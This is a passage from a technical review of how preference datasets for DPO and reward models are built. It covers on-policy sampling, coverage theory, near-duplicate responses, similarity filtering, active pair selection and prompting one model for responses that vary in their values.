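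Sun and colleagues also propose a test that a developer can run before training. For each prompt, a preference model compares two of the model's own responses with two from the other source, which makes four comparisons. If the model's own responses win more than half of all comparisons, the developer trains on those, and otherwise on the outside ones. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model's own responses won 62% at the start. For Zephyr they won 40%, rising to 66% after a round on UltraFeedback, and for Phi-2 they won 23%. (A caption in the paper gives the formula for this score the other way round, but the test makes sense only with this reading.)

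The test picked the better source in eight of the nine cases above, failing only for Zephyr after a round on its own responses. It also picked correctly in all six cases for two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. Since the test compares only quality, its success doesn't show that variety matters. But a developer who always chose the better-written set would have used Llama-3's responses instead of UltraFeedback's for Zephyr's first round and gained less than half as much.

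### Why the source of the samples matters in theory

In theory, the main advantage of on-policy sampling is that it can keep finding informative comparisons as the model improves. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, measure this with a quantity called coverage. They represent each response by a set of features and compare how much these vary in the sampled responses and in those of the ideal model. The coverage number *C* is the smallest number for which

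$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ideal}} \;\le\; C \cdot \mathrm{Var}_{\text{sampled}}$$

holds for every combination of features. A low *C* is better.

Suppose the only feature is whether an answer to the onion question recommends a knife or chilling. If a fraction *p* of answers recommend a knife, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is half the chance that two random answers give different advice. If the ideal model would recommend each half the time but the current model recommends a knife only 1% of the time, *C* is 0.25/0.0099, or about 25. If the current model recommended a knife 10% of the time, *C* would be 2.8. Pairs that give the same advice are uninformative here, so a model whose answers rarely differ needs many more samples to learn the same thing.

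Kim, Yun and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε grows like *C*/ε² for a method that uses only the starting model's samples. If the updated model instead draws a sufficiently large new batch after each round, the total grows like *C* ln(1/ε). Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 100 with the starting model's samples, but only by about 2 with the updated model's. Each round brings the model closer to the ideal, so the next batch covers the relevant differences better.

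This result rests on different assumptions from the finding that repeatedly training a model on its own output can narrow that output, so the two need not conflict. Kim, Yun and colleagues assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the ideal model keeps some variation in every feature. They also measure the ideal against the original reference model throughout, whereas Chen and colleagues prove complete collapse when the latest model becomes the reference in every round.

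Training on off-policy responses from a fixed source can be fast and effective if the responses are selected for coverage. Kim, Yun and colleagues design a sampler that chooses responses in advance to cover the features well, and combine it with ordinary sampling. With this mix, training needs only two rounds, and the number of samples no longer depends on how well the starting model covers the ideal one. The proof applies only to a simplified class of models.

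Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that if each response had its own independent probability, DPO would provide no training signal for responses missing from the data. It would raise the probability of a response in the data if that response beat the sampled responses it was compared with more often than the model predicted. They also show, in a simple mathematical model, that choosing the best of several samples strengthens the training signal most when the language model is far from its target.

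One experiment replaced UltraFeedback's preferred responses with the best of several samples from a Tülu 3 model, then trained that model on the resulting pairs. It beat a version trained on the original pairs 52.7% of the time, and 58.6% after another round with new samples. The rejected responses remained off-policy, so a model can benefit from training on its own samples even when only the preferred response in each pair comes from it.

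The probabilities of real responses aren't independent. When Kim, Bai and colleagues trained a model on one preference pair, both the preferred response and another response with a similar meaning became more likely. Raising the probability of the preferred response in a pair of near-copies may therefore also raise the probability of the rejected one, which DPO is meant to lower.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a formula that helps to explain the emojis. If the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l, DPO's ideal result is

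$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO makes a response more likely if it is more common among the preferred responses than among the rejected ones. If Gemma uses emojis and its responses are always preferred, DPO also makes emojis more likely. If one model writes both responses and emojis don't affect the score, emojis are equally common among the preferred and rejected responses, so DPO doesn't encourage them. The model learns nothing if the preferred and rejected responses have identical distributions.

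The formula also makes the preferred responses especially important, because the model can't easily learn to write something good that never appears among them. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, improving the preferred responses helped consistently, while changing the quality of the rejected ones had little effect. They argue that choosing pairs with a wide gap between the two responses works mainly because it tends to select better preferred responses. They also cite earlier work in which too much on-policy data made training unstable.

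When preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the mix of samples can determine which response ranks first, as the share of fan answers did with the 20 annotators. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any fixed mix, IPO fails to rank the best response first under some set of preferences.

On-policy sampling can help here because the model writes fewer poor answers as it improves, but by then it may also have stopped writing the best one. Chen and colleagues show that a suitable mix of samples always exists when one response beats all the others. However, finding that mix requires some knowledge of the preferences the developer is trying to learn.

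### Close in wording, but not in quality

In one experiment, Huang and Goyal ignored the reward margin. They took five responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B-Chat and paired the two that were closest in edit distance and log-probability. The model trained on these pairs had a win rate of 14.81% on AlpacaEval, compared with 22.36% for the model trained on the widest-margin pairs. The closest pairs produced less than a quarter as much improvement as the widest-margin pairs on AlpacaEval and about half as much on Arena-Hard. When Huang and Goyal kept the reward margin but chose pairs without using edit distance, the AlpacaEval win rate was 24.04%, the best in that comparison.

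Closeness thus helped only when the responses also differed in quality. "Chill the onion for 30 minutes" and "Chill the onion for 30 seconds" differ by one word, and that word determines whether the advice works. A model trained on this pair can learn that specific difference because the responses are otherwise identical. Huang and Goyal cite methods that create such pairs by having a stronger model revise a rejected response into a better one.

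"Before you cut it" and "before you slice it" also differ by one word, but annotators would value the two responses almost equally. If annotators choose each version half the time, their labels contain no preference for DPO to learn. If a reward model picks "slice" 55% of the time, DPO's ideal result at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of that version by (0.55/0.45)¹⁰, or about 7.4. A model that used each version equally often before training would then use "slice" 88% of the time.

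DCRM doesn't reliably separate these cases, because a very small distance can make up for a very small margin. A pair with a margin of 0.04, an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 30 scores about 0.000023. A pair of near-copies with a margin of 0.001, an edit distance of 2 and a log-probability difference of 1 scores about 0.000063, nearly three times as much, even though a margin that small could easily be noise in the reward model. A developer who wants close pairs therefore also needs evidence that the difference in quality is real, such as agreement among several annotators or a final answer that someone can check.

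## Removing duplicates or drawing candidates that differ

A developer who doesn't want to spend labels on near-copies can act at four points while building a preference dataset.

| Action | Repetition it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Remove repeated prompts | Several pools for the same question | Near-copies within each pool |
| Filter the candidate pool | Near-copies that a similarity measure can detect | Gaps where the model never wrote some kind of response |
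| Choose which pair to label | Labels on near-ties | Near-copies among the unlabelled responses |
| Change how the model draws candidates | Repetition in the pool from the start | Repetition that the new method doesn't target |

### Removing repeated prompts

Yao and colleagues started with about 15,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 and removed duplicates, leaving 14,272. They then had one model write four responses to each training prompt. If the onion question had been in the original list twice, removing one copy would have halved the number of onion responses. But with the 60–30–10 split of chilling, fan and knife answers, on average 46% of the pairs among the remaining four responses would still give the same advice.

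Their later quality filter didn't target repetition either. When Yao and colleagues sorted all the responses into 200 clusters by meaning, the 1,871 that passed the filter came from 184 clusters, and a random selection of the same size came from 187. These figures pool the responses to all prompts, so they are weak evidence about repetition among the candidates for a single prompt.

The pairs Yao and colleagues built to compare with DPO are more informative. Among the responses that passed, they found 614 prompts with both a desirable and an undesirable response, which gave 742 pairs. At least 1,228 of the 1,871 responses therefore share a prompt with another response, more than the low pass rate would suggest. Because there are more pairs than prompts, between 43 and 128 of these prompts must have two or more responses with the same label, and those responses could be near-copies.

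### Filtering the pool, step by step

To remove near-copies from a candidate pool, a developer can use this procedure:

1. Draw several responses to the prompt and convert each one into an embedding.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair, and form groups in which every two responses reach a chosen threshold.
3. Keep one response from each group.
4. If too few responses remain, draw more. Add a new response only if its similarity to every kept response is below the threshold, and stop after a fixed number of draws.

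To illustrate what the threshold does, suppose a pool has five responses to the onion question, with invented similarity values. Two recommend chilling and differ by one word, with a similarity of 0.97. A third recommends chilling in other words and has similarities of 0.84 and 0.83 to those two. The fan and knife responses have a similarity of 0.72 to each other and between 0.62 and 0.68 to the chilling responses.

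| Threshold | Responses kept | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 | Both one-word variants stay |
| 0.90 | 4 | One variant goes, but the paraphrase stays |
| 0.80 | 3 | One response remains for each kind of advice |
| 0.70 | 2 | The fan and knife responses merge, so one kind of advice disappears |
| 0.60 | 1 | Nothing remains to compare |

If the threshold is too high, the developer still pays for labels on near-copies, and if it is too low, the filter removes real alternatives. Drawing more responses may not make up for a low threshold. At 0.60, almost any new response about onions would be too similar to the one already kept, so the procedure would run until it reached its limit.

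Schaeffer and colleagues' data showed that no single threshold suits every prompt, so a developer could check a threshold by having two annotators label the same several hundred pairs just above it. If the annotators agree on the better response only about half the time, the pairs are probably near-ties, although strong but opposing tastes would give the same result.

Step 2 requires every pair of responses in a group to be similar. Under a looser rule, a response could join if it resembled any one member, and a chain of small changes could then put two very different answers in the same group. Either rule could still group "Don't chill the onion" with the opposite advice, because the two may have a similarity of 0.95. A classifier that detects contradictions, like the one Robert Kirk and colleagues used to measure diversity, could catch such cases.

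In step 3, it is safer to keep a random member of the group, or the one nearest its centre, than the one with the highest reward score. If equally good copies have scores with standard deviation *s*, the highest of three scores averages 0.85 *s* above the mean, and the highest of ten averages 1.54 *s* above it. Keeping the highest-scoring copy would therefore favour whichever answer the model repeats most.

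The number of draws needed in step 4 depends on how rare the missing answers are. With the 60–30–10 split, it takes about three draws on average to get two kinds of advice and about 11 to get all three. At a temperature of 0.5, the earlier approximation gives an average of about 47 draws to get all three.

### A pipeline that clusters its responses

*TaP* (2025) describes a preference dataset whose developers filtered the pool in a similar way. They had 65 language models answer each prompt, which made 2,080 possible pairs. To reduce the cost of labelling, they converted the responses into embeddings and sorted them into five clusters with K-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. They kept the response closest to each centre, except in the cluster containing GPT-4's response, where they kept GPT-4's so that every prompt had at least one good answer. This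 left five responses, or ten possible pairs, per prompt.

Keeping one response per cluster stops a popular answer from filling the pool. If 50 of the 65 models recommend chilling and their responses form one cluster, only one of those responses stays. But K-means always produces five clusters here, however similar the responses are. The five responses kept may be much the same when a question has a single correct answer, and one cluster may contain several ideas when the question is open-ended. A similarity threshold lets the number of responses vary with the prompt, but requires choosing that threshold.

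### Choosing pairs by predicted quality

Developers can also keep the pool as it is and choose carefully which two responses to send to annotators. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested nine ways to do this in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each UltraFeedback prompt, 30 open models from 12 families wrote one response each. A reward model with 20 small output networks estimated how good each response was, and the spread of the 20 estimates measured the model's uncertainty. A large Qwen model supplied labels by scoring responses from 1 to 5. After each batch of 64 prompts, the researchers retrained the 20 networks on the labels collected so far.

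They then used each set of pairs to train a Tülu 3 model with DPO and, separately, to train a new reward model. The table gives the gains in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for DPO and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

| Method | Pair it selects | Average scores of winner and loser | Gain with DPO | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | Older responses and labels | – | 3.7 | 29.5 |
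| Random | Any two responses | 4.5 and 3.6 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback rule | Best of four random responses and one of the other three | 4.7 and 3.8 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30 | 4.9 and 1.6 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | Responses from a large and a small Qwen model | 4.5 and 2.9 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | The two whose comparison looks most uncertain | 3.7 and 3.2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
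| DTS | Two that could each be the best | 4.9 and 4.6 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | A reliably good response and its strongest rival | 4.9 and 4.7 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | One that could be the best and one that could be the worst | 4.8 and 2.0 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The two with the largest plausible gap in quality | 4.7 and 2.1 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues introduced the last two methods. DRTS draws a random value from each response's range of plausible rewards and takes the response with the highest value, then draws again and takes the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB takes the pair with the biggest difference between the upper limit of one response's range and the lower limit of the other's. Both need labels for only two responses per prompt, whereas MaxMin needs scores for all 30.

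Both methods beat the original UltraFeedback pairs by more than eight points with DPO. The newer responses explain little of this, because random pairs from the same pool gained only 4.6 points. AlpacaEval accounts for much of the difference, but without it DRTS still gained an average of 8.3 points, compared with 4.0 for the original pairs. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from either method also outperformed models trained on 60,000 random pairs.

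The advantage depends on the training method. DRTS and the UltraFeedback rule both gained 18.1 points with SimPO, while random pairs gained 16.6. The saving is also in labels rather than computing, as the researchers estimate that generating all the candidate responses took 600 GPU-hours.

### What the selection does with near-copies

None of the nine methods selects for dissimilar text. DRTS and DeltaUCB will usually avoid near-copies, because two nearly identical responses should have nearly the same predicted reward, but their formulas don't rule out such pairs. Suppose two copies of a response each have a predicted reward of 0 and a plausible range from −1 to 1. DeltaUCB calculates a possible gap of 2 between them, even though their rewards must be equal. Two other responses, one clearly better than the other, with ranges of 1.0 to 1.4 and −0.2 to 0.2, have a possible gap of only 1.6,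 so DeltaUCB would select the copies.

InfoMax has the same problem. A developer could avoid it by calculating the gap separately with each of the 20 networks, since each network would give the copies nearly equal rewards. Such cases may be rare when 30 models write one response each, but they would matter more if a single model wrote the whole pool.

The scoring method makes near-copies harder to notice afterwards. When the Qwen judge gave whole-number scores, 14.7% of pairs tied. Melikidze and colleagues instead averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, and no pairs tied. This distinguishes good responses more finely, but it also ranks one response above the other in almost any pair of near-copies.

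Melikidze and colleagues also ran DRTS on smaller pools of models to see whether the variety of the pool mattered.

| Models in the pool | Average gain with DPO |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 11.2 |
| 15 largest | 1.7 |
| 15 smallest | 7.3 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 9.0 |

They conclude that diversity matters more than the number of models. The result shows that ten well-chosen models can be more useful than 15 similar ones, but the models in the two pools also differ in size, and therefore in quality. Large recent models nearly always scored close to 5, so a pool of them produces few poor responses to pair with good ones. The test doesn't show what happens when responses differ in content but are equally good, and the researchers leave explicit diversity requirements to future work.

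### Are near-ties worth labelling?

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for the opposite choice, which is to label pairs where it is still unclear which response is better. These tend to be near-ties. If a reward model already predicts with high confidence which response is better, another label on that pair adds little, even if the size of the gap is uncertain. In their experiments on real and synthetic preference data, this approach produced accurate reward models with fewer labels than existing methods.

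Near-copies are the worst case for this strategy because their estimated gap stays close to zero, so the method may keep selecting them for labeling. The theory excludes exact ties by assuming that every pair has a true gap above zero. The number of labels needed to find the winner grows roughly with the inverse square of that gap. A developer who follows Zhao and Jun's advice therefore has a particular reason to remove near-copies first.

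The results of Melikidze and colleagues are also evidence against choosing near-ties in some settings. DTS and MaxMinLCB selected pairs of strong responses with small gaps between them, and led to weaker reward models than random selection did. These results test Zhao and Jun's approach only indirectly, because DTS and MaxMinLCB chose pairs in which both responses looked good, while Zhao and Jun would choose pairs in which the winner was unclear.

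Lee and colleagues also found an advantage for prompts with consistently good responses when they grouped prompts by a reward model's scores. The AlpacaEval win rate was 27.6% for these prompts, against 5.2% for those with the widest spread in quality. This need not conflict with the success of DRTS, because Lee and colleagues selected prompts with their original responses, while Melikidze and colleagues chose which responses to use for each prompt. A prompt with four good responses may still contain a useful comparison, but MaxMinLCB's winners and losers averaged 4.9 and 4.7 out of 5, which left very little difference to learn from.

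There is less evidence that selecting pairs with dissimilar text helps. It hardly improved Shen and colleagues' larger reward models, and Huang and Goyal got better results by choosing pairs of similar responses that clearly differed in quality.

### Values that 21 models rarely express

Filtering and pair selection can use only responses the model has already written. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied what is missing from ordinary pools of responses. One of their examples is the message "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that draws on their faith and others want a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, annotators can't show that they would prefer one that draws on their faith.

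The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts and surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and picked one of four responses to each. One response was a default answer from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers selected the other three so that two took opposite positions on some value and one was balanced.

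The analysis focuses on two contrasts from research on the World Values Survey. The first is between traditional values, which emphasise religion and established beliefs, and secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The second is between survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, and self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy. A person's score on each contrast is the average position of the responses they chose, excluding any default answers.

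In every country, scores centred on the balanced position, with many people on each side. The researchers had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged where each answer fell. In English, all 21 models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both contrasts.

Part of the spread among people is probably noise. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned these two contrasts, or seven per contrast if evenly divided. Someone who picked at random among the three selected responses would get an average score with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's score varies less because it averages over more prompts. But noise can't explain why every model leans the same way while people's scores centre on the balanced position.

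Zhang, Milli and colleagues compared temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 and found that higher temperatures did not consistently widen the range of values in the responses. More random word choices can produce several versions of the same secular reply.

### Asking one model for four different responses

The standard method draws each candidate independently, so the model has no information about the others. Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead asked one model to write four candidates in a single reply, with the instruction to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model then writes each response with the earlier ones in its context. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely.

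They measured how often a set of four contained at least one response expressing a given value. The figures are averages over the models.

| Value | Four independent responses at temperature 1 | Four responses in one reply |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

If every prompt were equally likely to produce a traditional response, 15% coverage would mean that about 4% of independent responses were traditional. Reaching 60% coverage would take about 23 independent draws per prompt, and raising the coverage of survival values from 30% to 53% would take about nine. Both would take more draws if some prompts almost never produced such responses.

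Avoiding repeats can't account for the whole increase. If the new method only spread responses more evenly across sets, without changing each value's share of the responses to each prompt, coverage could rise by a factor of at most about 1.46. That maximum applies to a value with a 25% share, which would appear in every set of four, compared with 68% of sets under independent sampling. Coverage could then reach at most 22% for traditional values and 44% for survival values. It rose further than this, so the instruction must also have made these responses more common.

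A developer could sample a large pool of responses and select varied ones from it, without changing the responses' original probabilities during sampling. Zhang, Milli and colleagues mention determinantal point processes as an existing way to select varied sets. In a simple version with embeddings of length 1, the chance of selecting a given pair is proportional to 1 minus the square of their cosine similarity. This value is 0.06 for the one-word variants, which have a similarity of 0.97, and 0.56 for a chilling response and a fan response with a similarity of 0.66. The more varied pair would therefore be over nine times as likely to be selected, but this method couldn't supply a kind of response missing from the pool.

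Coverage also doesn't directly measure the number of near-copies. A set of four responses with one traditional response counts as covering that value even if the other three are almost identical. The prompt and the measure both concern variety in values, so the result may not carry over to variety in practical advice.

*FaST* (2025) introduces a smaller dataset that also uses one model to write varied candidates. GPT-4o wrote four responses to each of 100 questions, with instructions to vary their complexity, verbosity and tone. It then simulated how eight users with different tastes would choose among them, which gave 800 choices. All four responses may contain the same information, so a filter based on meaning might merge them. But they would not be approximate clones, because users who care about tone would value them differently.

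### Training on the more varied candidates

Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested whether the extra variety helps models learn. They prepared three sets of candidate responses to the opening prompts of PRISM conversations: independent responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated responses from the same Llama model. For each of the four values, a judge based on GPT-4o picked the response in a pair that expressed that value more.

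They then adapted two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in four ways. One was to show the model ten prompts with their preferred responses, without changing its parameters. The others were supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, DPO, and GRPO, which is a form of reinforcement learning. For GRPO, the judge compared the model's new responses with ones from the dataset.

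Models fine-tuned on either set of independent responses beat their original versions only about half the time, while those fine-tuned on negatively correlated responses won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Asking one model for variety was thus more effective than drawing from 21 models. It also helped with secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured, because a model can't learn what distinguishes a secular response from pairs in which both responses are secular.

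By a rough calculation, the new method can produce nearly four times as many useful pairs. If 4% of independent responses are traditional, about 8% of random pairs contain exactly one traditional response. If 60% of the varied sets contain exactly one, 30% of random pairs drawn from the varied sets do. These rates come from the survey prompts and may differ for PRISM's prompts.

The same judge labelled the training data and decided whether the trained models had improved. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, it matched their labels 85.8% of the time for traditional against secular-rational values and 78.3% for survival against self-expression. Zhang, Milli and colleagues argue that the test is still fair because the judge was the same for all three sets of candidates. This supports the comparison between sampling methods, but the win rates of 70% to 90% measure agreement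 with the judge, not with people. A model could have raised its win rate by learning a phrase that the judge tends to label as traditional. The win rates also cover only values, so they don't show whether the responses became more helpful.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang, Milli and colleagues then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. It is more than eight times the size of PRISM, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each comparison, the annotator chose a favourite from four responses. For the first turn of each conversation, the model wrote three responses in one reply, and the researchers added a default Llama response as the fourth.

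Near-copies can split the vote in this format. More varied responses should reduce the problem, although one of the three could still resemble the default. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see when a group divides its votes. For 44% of comparisons, the annotator also explained the choice, and these explanations may show whether the responses seemed equally good or people wanted different things.

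### Objections and replies

One objection to filtering is that it changes which comparisons the reward model learns from, so it can decide which answer wins, just as clones can. Among the 20 annotators, the knife scores higher than chilling when the filter leaves one response for each kind of onion advice, but chilling scored higher in the sample sharpened with a temperature of 0.5.

The unfiltered mix isn't neutral, though, since it depends on the temperature and the model. A better argument for keeping it is that users will mostly receive the kinds of answer the model writes most often, so learning which chilling answer is best may be more useful than learning about knives. Developers who filter can preserve these frequencies by recording the size of each group beforehand and using the sizes as weights later. Alternatively, they can keep every response and use the weighted fit that Procaccia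 and colleagues propose.

A filter may also discard pairs that isolate one important difference. It would probably group "Chill the onion for 30 minutes" with "Chill the onion for 30 seconds", and a working program with a version that has a single bug. Selecting closer pairs improved training in Huang and Goyal's experiments, as long as the responses also differed in quality.

The best safeguard is to require more than similar text before merging two responses. A developer can keep a close pair if a test, a known answer or several annotators show that one response is reliably better. This takes more work than applying a simple similarity threshold, and open-ended questions may need many labels. It may therefore make sense to filter responses to open-ended prompts strictly and leave code and mathematics mostly unfiltered.

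The objection to prompting for variety is that the responses are not fully on-policy. Judging by the coverage figures, the instruction makes the model express some values more or less often than it otherwise would. A model asked for diverse values may also exaggerate them, and annotators would then be choosing between extreme versions of those values. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned more from its own ordinary responses than from UltraFeedback's more varied ones.

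Zhang, Milli and colleagues reply that models have learned about the missing values but don't express them by default, so ordinary sampling can't reveal who would prefer them. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their own method can only reinforce or discourage what the model already tends to write. Some of Sun and colleagues' results favour a model's own responses, but Zephyr did best when it started with varied outside ones.

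Developers can also measure how far a prompted response departs from the model's usual output by calculating its probability under the plain prompt. They could discard the least likely responses, but a strict cutoff would remove the rare values that the method is meant to add. Including a default response, as Community Alignment does, avoids having to set a cutoff and lets annotators reject all the prompted alternatives.
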